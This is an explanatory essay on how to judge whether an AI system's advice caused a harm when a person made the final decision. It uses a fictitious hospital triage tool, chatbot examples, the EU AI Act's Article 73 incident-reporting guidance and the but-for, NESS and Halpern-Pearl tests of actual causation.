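# Attributing harm to AI advice when a human makes the decision

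## What is being asked when a harm is traced to AI advice?

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A hospital program estimates how urgently a patient needs care, and a clinician decides whether to admit the patient. A chatbot answers a question about a drug, and the person who asked decides how much to take. If someone is then harmed, a regulator, a court or the company that built the system may want to know whether the advice caused it. This is harder to establish than when a machine acts by itself, because a person made the final decision and might have made the same one without the advice.

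An AI system gives a person an output, which here includes both what the system said and any warning it failed to give. That person, the decision-maker, then acts or refrains from acting, and an outcome follows. If the output can affect the outcome only through the decision, then on the simplest understanding of "cause", it caused the harm only if, in that case, a different output would have led to a different decision and that decision would have spared the victim. The first condition fails if a clinician had already decided to discharge a patient before seeing the output, and the second fails if the patient's disease would have killed them in hospital too.

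The link from the AI's output to the person's decision is usually the less clear one, because people decide for several reasons at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* points out that advice can contribute to a decision even when no one can show that the person would have acted differently without it.

### One case, a group, and who should answer

Somebody who asks whether the AI "caused the harm" may want to know whether one output caused one patient's injury. They may want to know how many injuries outputs of this kind caused last year. Or they may want to know who should answer for the injury, for example by paying for it or changing the product. Evidence that answers one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

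*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the difference between causation in a group and causation in an individual case with a lawsuit. In 2014 more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. They had to prove general causation, that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then specific causation, that it did so in the individual women. The court found general causation unproven for doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg but was willing to consider it for 80 mg. It found specific causation unproven in the two test cases. Philosophers make much the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) contrasts general claims such as "smoking causes cancer" with claims that one particular event caused another, which are called claims of actual causation.

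A "yes" in the single case means that the output was a cause of the harm, but not necessarily the only one. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives the example of Ted, who smoked for twenty years, lived beside a busy road and developed lung cancer. Smoking and polluted air may both have caused the cancer, so the probabilities that each did can add up to more than one. In the same way, a wrong output and a hurried clinician can both be causes of one injury.

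In law, causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for being responsible for it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Employers, for example, are responsible for harm that their employees cause. Someone who causes harm may owe nothing if the law neither forbids the conduct nor attaches liability to it.

People tend to confuse cause with responsibility. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about chains of events in which a human and an AI system both contributed to a harm. When the experimenters swapped the two roles, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause, even where both performed the same action. They also judged the developer highly causal despite the developer's distance from the harm, and this lowered how much they attributed to the human user but not to the AI. If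 the same action counts as more of a cause when a person performs it, the ratings must reflect something besides how the harm depended on the action, probably views about agency and blame. An auditor therefore can't use these intuitions to establish what caused a harm, even if they matter to a jury.

### Ann and the medicine

Even exact data about a group would not settle what caused the outcome in a single case. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) illustrates this with a hypothetical medicine. In the example, randomised trials have established exactly how much the medicine helps schoolchildren: it raises the share in good health from one third to two thirds. Ann took the medicine and is healthy, but the trial results can't establish whether she is healthy *because* she took it.

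Two quite different accounts fit the trial results:

- The medicine helps one child in three and makes no difference to the others. A third of the children would have been healthy anyway. Among the healthy children who took it, then, half owe their health to it, and the chance that it helped Ann is 1 in 2.
- The medicine cures every child who would otherwise have been ill (two in three) and makes the remaining third ill. Now every healthy child who took it owes their health to it, so it certainly helped Ann.

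Recruiting more children would not help to choose between these accounts, since both predict the same share of healthy children with the medicine and the same share without it. They differ in how each child's outcome with the medicine pairs with that child's outcome without it, and nobody sees the same child both take the medicine and not take it.

The trial solves the problem of predicting what will happen if children take the medicine. Dawid and his co-authors call this a problem of "effects of causes", and Ann's a problem of "causes of effects". Dawid and Musio stress how odd the second kind is. When a doctor forecasts an illness, the illness is an unknown event, and data on similar patients bear on it directly. Ann's case has no unknown event. She took the medicine and she is well, and only the relation between those two facts is uncertain.

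A hospital deciding whether to buy an advice tool has an effects-of-causes problem, and a trial is the right way to address it. An investigator holding the file of one injured patient has a causes-of-effects problem. The investigator needs to check the log, but that only establishes what the tool displayed, not whether it caused the injury. Dawid and Musio make the same point about drugs. Even if we can infer from a patient's diabetes that she had taken Lipitor, the Lipitor might not have caused her diabetes.

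The group question falls between the two. On either account, if 300 children take the medicine, 100 more of them will be healthy than without it. That excess is an effect of a cause, and a trial can measure it. But the number of children the medicine *helped* is 100 on the first account and 200 on the second, because on the second it also made 100 children ill. "How many harms did the advice cause?" is ambiguous in the same way whenever wrong advice might sometimes protect somebody by accident.

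### What would have happened otherwise

Both of Ann's possible histories rest on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. One example is "Had Ann not taken the medicine, she would have been ill." The philosopher David Lewis, whose theory shaped much of the modern debate, held that a cause makes a difference compared with what would have happened without it. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, applies this idea to medicine. A treatment has an effect on an individual, compared with some alternative, if that individual's outcome would differ between the two. Researchers can observe at most one of these outcomes, so they usually rely on averages over many people. Höfler allows for exceptions where the event leaves its own evidence, such as a bullet in a body that matches a particular gun. A clinician's decision seldom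 leaves such clear evidence of what prompted it.

Anyone asking whether advice caused a harm has to specify the alternative. A woman who took two aspirins for a headache might instead have taken none, or three, or some paracetamol, or, as Dawid and colleagues suggest, gone to bed with a wet towel round her head. Each comparison may give a different answer. For AI advice, the alternative, or baseline, might be correct advice from the same tool, no tool, or advice from another source.

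Structural causal models are the usual tool for working out counterfactuals systematically. A model consists of variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) uses the example of a forest fire, which starts if lightning strikes or an arsonist lights a match. The model takes dry wood and enough oxygen as given background conditions. Each equation represents one mechanism, which an outside action can change without changing the others. To find out what would have happened without the lightning, one removes any equation for the lightning, sets the lightning to "no", keeps the background the same and solves the equations again. Whether there is a fire now depends only on the match. The procedure works in only one direction, so setting the fire to "no", as a fire crew might, does not change the lightning.

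Halpern and Pearl's method needs causal claims as input, but they argue that this isn't circular, because the inputs are general (lightning can start fires) and the output concerns one fire on one day. They concede that two closely related models of the same events can give opposite verdicts. They count this as an advantage because it moves the argument to the choice of model, where they think it belongs. That is reasonable when two experts disagree about one fire. For someone with several thousand files, though, a single modelling choice can shift many verdicts in the same direction.

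We must also choose which facts to carry over into the imagined world. Dawid and Musio discuss the cases in which American states sued tobacco companies for the extra health costs caused by the companies' silence about the dangers of smoking. If the companies had spoken up, people would have quit smoking and lived longer, and might have cost the health services more. The claim therefore seems to depend on imagining a world in which people live exactly as long as they did but in better health. Dawid and Musio conclude that no single rule identifies the right world in every context. The difficulty is smaller when the only thing to change is a line of text on a screen.

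### A triage tool with fixed numbers

A fictitious hospital makes all this concrete. The numbers are invented, and chosen to be easy to work with.

Ten thousand patients arrive with the same serious disease, and a triage tool sorts them by urgency. It assesses 9,000 correctly and wrongly labels the other 1,000 "low risk". This example assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike. A real tool may well go wrong on unusual patients, whose prospects already differ, and simply comparing the two groups would then be misleading.

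A clinician sees the label and either sends the patient home or keeps them in hospital. How often clinicians send patients home depends on the advice they have:

| Advice | Patients sent home |
|---|---|
| Correct advice | 10% |
| No tool | 20% |
| Wrong advice ("low risk") | 40% |

The "no tool" row shows what the same clinicians would do with similar patients if the hospital had never installed the tool. Of the patients sent home, 50% come to harm, compared with 10% of those kept in hospital. These rates are the same whatever the tool displayed, because the advice affects patients only through the clinician's decision. A wrong label has no effect on a patient whom the clinician keeps in hospital anyway.

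In symbols, write X for the output, with X = 1 for wrong advice and X = 0 for correct advice; M for the decision, with M = 1 if the clinician sends the patient home; and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for harm. A structural causal model of the hospital then has two equations:

M = f(X, U)

Y = g(M, V)

U stands for everything else that influences the clinician's decision, such as how ill the patient looks and how many beds are free. V stands for everything else that affects how the patient fares. X does not appear in the second equation, which means that in the model the advice affects the patient only through the decision.

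Suppose a clinician sent one of the 1,000 patients home and that patient came to harm. To find out whether the advice caused the harm, with correct advice as the baseline, we would keep U and V as they were that day, set X to 0, and work out the decision and then the outcome. But nobody in the hospital knows U or V, and Dawid and Musio doubt that anyone could, because a background that fully determined the outcome would have to be "fantastically rich". The percentages in the example summarise how U and V are distributed across thousands of patients. They don't show which patients would have stayed in hospital had the label been correct, just as the trial doesn't show which children the medicine helped.

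### What an auditor has to deliver

An auditor here is anyone who must judge the AI's contribution after the fact, whether for a regulator, the company, an incident inquiry or research. Sometimes the auditor must decide whether the advice caused one patient's harm. Formal tests of actual causation give rules for deciding this, given a model of the case. At other times the auditor must count how many of the harms among the 1,000 would not have occurred under the baseline. Epidemiological methods estimate this excess from rates and, with more assumptions, can also estimate the probability that advice caused a given harm. Both methods require evidence of how the AI's output affects decisions, and experiments on how people respond to wrong advice provide it.

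An auditor may also have to decide only whether to report an incident or investigate it further, which requires less certainty. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73* (2024), the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and in any event within 15 days. The European Commission's draft guidance on that duty (2025) accepts indirect causation. The law firm Freshfields explains that an output that contributes to harm through a human decision can therefore still trigger a report, provided the use was intended or reasonably foreseeable. One of the Commission's examples is a patient who is wrongly classified as low risk and whose condition is then missed. The supplier of the fictitious triage tool could thus have to report a patient's case to the authorities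 before it was settled whether the tool's advice had caused the harm.

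## Would the harm have happened without the output?

The simplest test of actual causation is the but-for test, which says that the output caused the harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The test is known to give the wrong answer when two factors were each enough to cause the harm, or when one factor caused it before another could. Most harms that follow AI advice involve neither situation, and the difficulty with them is finding out what would have happened without the output and deciding what "without the output" means.

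### One patient, step by step

Suppose the triage tool wrongly labelled a patient "low risk", and the clinician read the label and sent him home, where he came to harm. X, M and Y then all equal 1. To apply the test with correct advice as the baseline, the auditor sets X to 0 and solves the model's two equations again.

1. What would the clinician have done? This means solving M = f(0, U). If she would have sent him home anyway, he would have come to the same harm, and the label did not cause it.
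2. If she would have kept him in hospital, what would have happened to him there? This means solving Y = g(0, V). The label caused the harm only if he would have escaped it.

The second step is a medical question. In the example, 10% of the patients kept in hospital also come to harm, so staying in hospital might not have prevented it. A specialist can look at how far the disease had advanced and whether hospital treatment works at that stage. The specialist may remain unsure, but will be working with a familiar kind of evidence.

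The auditor first has to say what the clinician would have concluded if the tool had given her different output, with everything else that influenced her unchanged, including how much she trusted the tool.

### Evidence about what the clinician would have done

Sometimes the log is enough to answer the question. If the clinician opened the label only after discharging the patient, the label can't have influenced the discharge.

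If the clinician did see the label in time, the best evidence of its effect is a judgement she recorded beforehand. Suppose the hospital asks clinicians to enter a provisional decision before the label appears. If she entered "keep in hospital" and then sent the patient home, the label probably changed her mind, unless a blood result or a bed shortage intervened. If she entered "send home", that is good evidence of what she would have done without the tool, but much weaker evidence of what she would have done with correct advice, because a warning might have changed her mind. However, a clinician who knows that the tool's answer is coming may think less hard about her own.

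Similar cases also help. Clinicians in the example send home 100 of every 1,000 such patients when the advice is correct and 400 when it is wrong. Even if all of those 100 are among the 400, the other 300 would have stayed in hospital with correct advice, so the wrong advice changed the decision for at least three in four of the patients sent home on it. The auditor can work this out without knowing what any clinician was thinking, but can't tell whether this patient is one of the 300. The clinician's own past decisions would help the auditor judge that, provided the earlier patients were similar. The auditor should compare a patient who looked well on arrival with others who looked well, but files often don't record how patients looked.

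The clinician's own account is the easiest evidence to get and usually the weakest. She may remember reading the label, but she can only guess what she would have done with a different one. She makes that guess knowing that the patient came to harm, which makes the warning signs look plainer than they did at the time. Her interests could bias her answer in either direction, because blaming the tool may reduce her share of the fault, while admitting that she followed it may look unprofessional. Even if she is honest, she may not know which consideration decided her choice. An account she gave before the harm came to light is stronger evidence, because she had no bad outcome to explain.

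In a close call, there may be no definite answer to whether the decision would have been different without the output. With a borderline patient, the same clinician might have made either decision after seeing the same label, depending on something as minor as the order in which she read the file. The auditor can then establish at most a probability that she would have decided differently without the label, and someone has to decide how high that probability must be to attribute the harm to it.

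### The answer depends on the baseline

Now suppose, unrealistically, that the auditor knows everything about this case. The clinician thought that the patient looked fairly well and would have sent him home unless something alarmed her. He would have been fine in hospital. The but-for test still gives different answers for different baselines:

| Instead of the wrong label | Clinician's decision | Patient | Did the label cause the harm? |
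|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Keeps him in | Unharmed | Yes |
| No tool | Sends him home | Harmed | No |
| A colleague who also thinks he looks well | Sends him home | Harmed | No |
| A message that the tool can't assess him, which makes her look again | Keeps him in | Unharmed | Yes |

The clinician and the patient are the same in each row. With correct advice as the baseline, the "yes" means that the tool's mistake mattered. With no tool as the baseline, the "no" means that the patient was no worse off than if the hospital had never bought the tool. Both answers are true, and the patient's lawyer will probably cite the first and the supplier the second.

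The right baseline depends on what the auditor wants to know. An engineer looking for errors to fix should compare the output with correct advice, while a hospital deciding whether to keep the tool should compare it with having no tool. The baseline also affects how many harms across a group are attributed to the tool. No tool is always right, but comparing one with correct advice doesn't imply that its supplier should have done better, because the but-for test doesn't determine responsibility.

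Each baseline also needs its own evidence. In the model of the hospital, X has only two values, correct and wrong. To compare the label with a colleague's opinion, the auditor would have to add a third value for that opinion and find out how clinicians respond to colleagues.

### Why a chatbot has no obvious baseline

The triage tool has one task, each patient has a correct label, and the hospital may have records of how it managed before it had the tool. But when someone asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller is safe with another medicine, several replies may be acceptable. The chatbot could give a dose, tell the user to ask a pharmacist, or first ask about kidney disease. Each reply might lead the user to do something different, so "correct advice" does not identify a single alternative to compare with the actual output.

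"No chatbot" is just as vague, because the user might have searched the web, called a friend, asked another chatbot or guessed. If a web search would have turned up the same wrong dose, the chatbot's answer fails the but-for test against that baseline, even though the user took the dose because of the chatbot, which makes this a case of preemption. Using a refusal to answer as the baseline raises the same problem, because the result depends on where the user would have gone next.

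In a long conversation, the auditor also has to choose how much to replace. If the harmful reply came after forty others, replacing only that reply leaves the user with whatever the first forty led them to believe. Replacing the whole conversation is a much larger change and harder to imagine in detail. A chatbot also often gives different answers to the same question, so "what it would otherwise have said" may be a range of replies.

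An auditor can avoid some of this problem by comparing the reply with a set baseline, such as what a competent pharmacist would have told the same user. I don't see how the facts of the case could supply that baseline, so the auditor has to choose one, and should do so before looking at the outcomes. Otherwise the auditor can too easily pick the baseline that gives the expected answer.

### When the output is a missing warning

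The but-for test works the same way for a failure to warn. The auditor supposes that the output had included the missing warning and asks whether the person would have noticed it, believed it and acted on it in time. There is usually less evidence than for a wrong statement, because the person had no warning to react to.

The larger problem is that too many omissions pass the test. If a chatbot failed to warn a user about a dangerous combination of drugs, so did the user's neighbour and every website the user had open, and a warning from any of them might have prevented the harm. To shorten the list, we ask who was supposed to warn the user, which depends on expectations about conduct as well as causal facts. The expectation is clear for the triage tool, because its purpose is to pick out urgent patients. People may disagree about what to expect from a general chatbot, so the auditor should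 record which warning was missing and why anyone should have expected it.

The label "low risk" can count as either kind of error, because it is a false statement and also a missing warning. Treating it as a false statement means asking what the clinician would have done without the tool, while treating it as a missing warning means asking what she would have done with correct advice. For the patient in the table, the two questions lead to opposite conclusions about whether the harm would have happened anyway, so the auditor's description of the error can decide the case.

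### The European Commission's definition

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which covers the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, proposes a but-for test for cases of this kind. It treats a malfunction or other incident as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have happened without it.

The phrase "in its concrete form" makes this test broader than the ordinary one. Suppose the patient died at home on Tuesday and would otherwise have died in hospital on Friday. He would have died anyway, so the label caused the harm only if the harm is his death in its concrete form. That seems right where three days of life matter. But the Commission doesn't explain how much detail counts. If every detail did, almost any output that changed what happened to a dying patient would be a cause of his death.

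At least for the triage tool, the "it" in the definition determines the baseline. The auditor has to imagine the same tool without the malfunction. The Commission understands a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or to reach the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation, and it lists misclassifications among its examples. Without the misclassification, the clinician would have seen a correct label. The supplier therefore can't reply that she would also have sent the patient home if she hadn't had the tool.

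The fictitious tool's 1,000 errors are an awkward case if the supplier's documentation promises 90% accuracy. They are within the stated performance, but each is a misclassification, which is on the Commission's list. Temporary downtime is also on the list. Because an outage leaves the clinician without a tool, and the comparison is with a working one, an AI system that displayed nothing could count as a cause of harm.

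The required level of certainty is less clear. The Commission adds in brackets that it is enough if the harm was "reasonably likely respectively more probable not to have occurred". "More probable" most naturally means more probable than not, or above 50%. "Reasonably likely" could mean less than that, so a 40% chance that the patient would have avoided the harm might meet one standard and fail the other. A reasonable likelihood of a causal link is already enough for a report under the EU AI Act, so the draft may also add a second likelihood test to the first.

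Both steps of the test have to hold. An investigator may be 70% confident that the clinician would have kept the patient in without the label, and 70% confident that he would have escaped harm if she had. The investigator is then only 49% confident that the label caused the harm.

### Do the Commission's examples fit its definition?

The Commission gives four examples of indirect causation:

- An AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a physician makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision as a result, and the patient comes to harm.
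- A credit-scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable, and the lender refuses a loan on that basis.
- A system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.
- A recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer pursues only the applications that are left.

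The first three assume that the person decided as they did because of the output, which is what an auditor finds hardest to establish. The Commission offers no method for establishing it. The low-risk example also leaves the baseline unclear. "Otherwise" could mean if the classification had been correct, or if the doctor had assessed the patient alone. For the patient in the table, the answer is yes on the first reading and no on the second. The definition of malfunction supports the first reading, though "easily identified" suggests the second.

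The recruitment example is different because no person considers the discarded applications. The employer made its decision earlier, when it chose to rely on the filter. The system almost certainly removed the candidate, but even a highly qualified candidate might not have got the job without the filter. The but-for test is therefore easy to pass if the harm is the loss of a fair chance, but harder if it is the loss of the job.

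Some of the examples may illustrate causation without being reportable. A refused loan would have to count as an infringement of fundamental rights, and elsewhere in the draft the European Commission limits these to significant interference on a large scale. For AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, so it would not cover the injuries in the two medical examples. It also would not cover an injury to the patient in the running example if the triage tool counts as a medical device. The supplier would have to look to the EU's medical-device rules instead.

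The Commission also excludes incidents that are due to wrong, unexpected use or to "unexpected errors by the system-users". In its own example of a reportable incident, however, a physician makes an error by accepting a wrong analysis of a scan. The example is consistent with the exclusion only if following wrong advice is an expected error. That is a fair assumption, since automation bias is a familiar tendency. The exclusion more plausibly covers a clinician who reads the label on another patient's file. On this reading, evidence of how often users make a given mistake helps to decide whether the provider must report its consequences.

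Even so, the exclusion is hard to reconcile with a but-for test. A misclassification and an unexpected slip by the user can both be necessary for the same injury, while "due to" can be read as requiring a choice between them. It would be more consistent to exclude only cases where the same harm would have happened without any malfunction, but the draft doesn't say that.

### Is the guidance final, and does the duty apply yet?

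The European Commission's guidance on serious AI incidents still seems to be a draft in December 2026. The Commission invited comments on it from 26 September to 7 November 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*), but none appears to exist. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists the guidance as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which takes account of the 2026 amendment of the AI Act.

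That amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has made it debatable when the duty starts. It was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It postpones the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is not in the postponed part of the Act, and the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, so one could conclude that providers already have to report. Latvijas Banka, however, gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for the reporting duty as well.

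The later dates look right, because only providers of high-risk systems have to report, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. Under the European Union's amended transitional rules, the Act will also not bind operators of high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin to apply, unless they significantly change the system's design after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A supplier that sells a tool today and doesn't change its design may therefore have no duty to report under Article 73 even in 2029.

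## What do the NESS test and the Halpern-Pearl definition say where but-for fails?

Suppose the hospital also employs a second reader, a doctor who judges each file independently of the triage tool, and the clinician sends a patient home if either the tool or the reader rates him "low risk". Both wrongly give one patient that rating, and he goes home and comes to harm. Either rating alone would have sent him home, so neither passes the but-for test. The tool's supplier and the reader can each truthfully say that the harm would have happened anyway, even though the clinician relied only on their advice.

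The but-for test can fail when more than one factor is enough to produce a harm. Philosophers call this overdetermination when the factors act together, and preemption when one produces the harm before another can. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) give an example of each in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*. Two factories discharge waste into a lake, and either discharge is enough to make the water untreatable for a village downstream. If both discharge at once, the village's loss is overdetermined. If one discharges a few hours earlier, it preempts the other. In both cases factory waste deprives the village of water, but neither factory passes the but-for test because the other's discharge would have been enough.

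### The NESS test

The best-known remedy among lawyers is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to John Stuart Mill's idea that an effect follows from a set of conditions that are sufficient only together. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré built a legal test on this idea, and the American legal scholar Richard Wright named it and developed it from 1985. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, report that most scholars prefer Wright's analysis to Hart and Honoré's. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recommends that Scottish courts consider replacing but-for and its exceptions with the NESS test.

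In Wright's formulation, a condition caused a result if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was enough for the result, and that would not have been enough without it. The tool's label passes this test because the label alone was enough to send the patient home, and removing it leaves the set empty. The reader's opinion passes for the same reason. The patient would have gone home even without the label, but the label only has to be necessary for its own set to be enough. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, therefore treat but-for as a special case of NESS that works only when the result is not overdetermined.

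The NESS test's results depend heavily on what "sufficient" means, and *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) argues that the test leaves this undefined. Halpern takes an example from Wright. Victoria drinks tea that Paula has poisoned, but Sharon shoots her dead before the poison can act. The shot caused her death, yet the poisoning also seems to pass the test, because the poisoning and the drinking together look sufficient for her death and the drinking alone does not. Wright answers that the set is sufficient only if it also includes Victoria being alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition doesn't make the set any more sufficient, because once she has drunk the tea, either she is alive when the poison acts and dies of it, or she is already dead. And if the set must include such conditions, it is hard to know where to stop, since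 the poison also kills Victoria only if she isn't immune to it and nobody has given her an antidote.

Halpern's own repair requires the set to stay sufficient when we add any other facts that were true at the time. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) shows that this fails in a simple case. A trainee assassin loses his nerve, so his supervisor shoots the victim instead. The victim would have lived without the supervisor's shot, so the shot should count as a cause. But one of the two was bound to shoot, so in Halpern's sense no further condition is needed to guarantee the death, and the shot isn't a necessary element of any sufficient set.

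Beckers's solution is to work out sufficiency one equation at a time:

1. A set of values is sufficient for a result if the equation for that result produces it whatever values the other variables take.
2. A factor is a direct cause if it and the rest of some set really obtained, the whole set is sufficient, and the rest of the set is not.
3. A factor is a cause if a chain of direct causes leads from it to the result.

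Victoria's case then needs a variable for whether the poison acts. Writing ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the equations are:

Poison acts = poisoned tea ∧ ¬shot

Death = poison acts ∨ shot

The poison never acted, so no chain leads from the tea to the death, while the shot is sufficient for the death by itself. Wright's extra condition now has a place, as a link in the chain. (The model takes for granted that she drank the tea.)

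A test based on chains can still count too many things as causes. Suppose a label prompts the clinician to sign a discharge only if she hasn't already signed one. If she hasn't and the label prompts her to, her earlier failure to sign starts a chain that ends in the discharge, even though signing earlier would also have discharged the patient. Beckers therefore adds that a cause must make a difference to how the result came about. This means that at least one alternative to the cause would not produce the result by the same chain or part of it. He calls this the Counterfactual NESS definition. It gives the same answer as the plain test about the AI's output in all five cases below.

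### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl relax the but-for test. They still ask whether the result would have happened without the factor, but they let us hold some other facts fixed. Their standard example has Suzy and Billy each throwing a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, which makes her throw a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because there is no fact about what happened that we could hold fixed to make the shattering depend on it.

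*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the simplest version of the definition. Let C be the candidate cause, which may be one variable or several, c its actual value, and E the effect. K is the model (M already stands for the decision) and u is the background. "(K, u) ⊨ E" means that E is true in that model with that background, and "[C ← c′]" means "if we set C to c′". C = c is an actual cause of E if three conditions hold.

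AC1: (K, u) ⊨ C = c and (K, u) ⊨ E

The candidate cause and the effect both happened.

AC2: for some set of other variables W, with actual values w, and some alternative value c′, (K, u) ⊨ [C ← c′, W ← w] ¬E

The Halpern-Pearl definition requires that the effect disappear when we change the cause and hold some set of facts as they were. If that set is empty, this is the but-for test.

AC3: no smaller part of C satisfies AC1 and AC2

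This keeps out idle extras. Without it, Halpern notes, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

The 2001 and 2005 versions differ only in AC2. Both let us set the variables in W to values they never had, so we can also imagine that Billy didn't throw. By itself, this would wrongly make Billy's throw a cause, because we could imagine Suzy not throwing. The 2001 version adds a second half to AC2 to prevent this. With the cause at its actual value and W at its imagined values, the effect must still occur, even if we reset any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this requirement because the bottle stays whole if Suzy doesn't throw and we reset "Billy's rock hits" to "no". The 2005 version is stricter, since the effect must also occur when we make only some of the imagined changes. The 2015 version needs no second half,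 because everything in W keeps its actual value. Halpern proves that any cause under the 2015 version, or part of one, is also a cause under both earlier versions, but the reverse doesn't hold.

In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) constructs twelve definitions from the NESS idea of a necessary element of a sufficient set and proves that one of them is equivalent to the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. The two earlier versions match none of the twelve. They let the variables in W take values that never occurred, so those conditions can't simply be read as a set that was actually sufficient.

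### Five cases

X, M and Y still stand for the wrong output, the decision to send the patient home and the harm. To keep the focus on the decision, assume this patient is harmed if sent home and safe in hospital, so Y = M. Only the override case needs a different equation.

Take the second reader first, with R = 1 for the reader's "low risk". Either opinion is enough:

M = X ∨ R

The label fails but-for and passes NESS. Under the 2015 definition, we set X to 0 and can hold other variables at their actual values. The patient still goes home whether or not we hold R at 1, and holding M at 1 doesn't change that, so the label is not a cause by itself. If X and R both change to 0, the patient stays in hospital and is safe. The pair satisfies AC2 and neither member does so alone, so the pair is the cause and the label is part of it. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, we may suppose that the reader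 disagreed (R = 0). The outcome then depends on the label, so the label counts as a full cause.

Now suppose that the clinician had signed the discharge before she opened the output. S = 1 means that she signed on her own judgement, and L = 1 that the label prompts the discharge, which it can do only if she hasn't signed:

L = X ∧ ¬S

M = S ∨ L

The clinician signed, so L = 0, and the label isn't a cause under any of the tests. But-for also wrongly rules out her signature, because without it the label would have sent the patient home. Under NESS her signature is a cause because it was enough by itself. Under Halpern-Pearl it is a cause because the patient stays if we hold L at 0 and remove the signature. These equations assume that the signature was final. If a correct label could still have made her call the patient back, the tool's error did matter, and but-for is enough to show it.

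The AI's advice can also be the preempting cause, as with the chatbot whose user would otherwise have found the same wrong dose on the web. If B = 1 means that the user searches the web, then B = ¬X and M = X ∨ B. The answer fails the but-for test. But the user never searched, and if we hold B at 0 and remove the answer, the user does not take the dose. The answer is a cause under both NESS and Halpern-Pearl. The company can still argue that the user ended up no worse off. Wright and Puppe count such arguments among the limits on legal responsibility, which are considered after causation is established, and say that people often confuse them with the but-for test.

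If the clinician discharges patients only when the tool and the reader agree, the equation becomes:

M = X ∧ R

If either opinion had been different, the patient would have stayed in hospital. Both opinions are therefore but-for causes, and any but-for cause also counts as a cause under the NESS test and all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition.

In the fourth case the tool should have raised an alert and didn't. X = 1 now stands for its silence, and the clinician would have kept the patient in if it had warned her:

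M = X

The silence is a cause under every test. But NESS and Halpern-Pearl admit as many omissions as but-for does. If a doctor from another ward could also have warned her, and N = 1 when he didn't, then M = X ∧ N and his silence also counts as a cause.

Finally, the clinician overrides the tool. It wrongly says "low risk", she keeps the patient in hospital, and he comes to harm there anyway. F = 0 means that she doesn't follow the label, and D = 1 that the disease harms him in spite of treatment:

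M = X ∧ F

Y = M ∨ D

With F at 0 the label is ignored and has no effect on anything, so it fails but-for, NESS and the 2015 definition. The 2001 version makes it a cause if the model goes straight from X, F and D to the harm, but not if the model has a separate variable for the decision. Halpern discusses a similar case, in which A loads a gun for B, who never fires it, and C kills a prisoner with a gun he loaded himself. The 2001 version makes A's loading a cause of the death, because it allows us to imagine that B fired and C didn't. Halpern and Pearl tightened the definition in 2005 to deal with examples of this type.

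The table gives the verdicts on the tool's output.

| Case | Equation for the decision | But-for | NESS | Halpern-Pearl 2015 | Halpern-Pearl 2001 and 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or reader is enough | M = X ∨ R | No | Yes | Part of a cause | Yes |
| Discharge already signed | M = S ∨ L, with L = X ∧ ¬S | No | No | No | No |
| Tool and reader both needed | M = X ∧ R | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
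| Missed alert | M = X | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Override | M = X ∧ F | No | No | No | No (2001: yes if the model omits M) |

### What "part of a cause" means

The tests clearly disagree about the output only when either opinion was enough on its own. In that case, the label is part of a cause under the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. The reader actually said "low risk", and changing the label makes no difference while that opinion is held fixed. Under this version, we can change the reader's opinion only by including it in the candidate cause, so the candidate cause must contain both the label and the reader's opinion.

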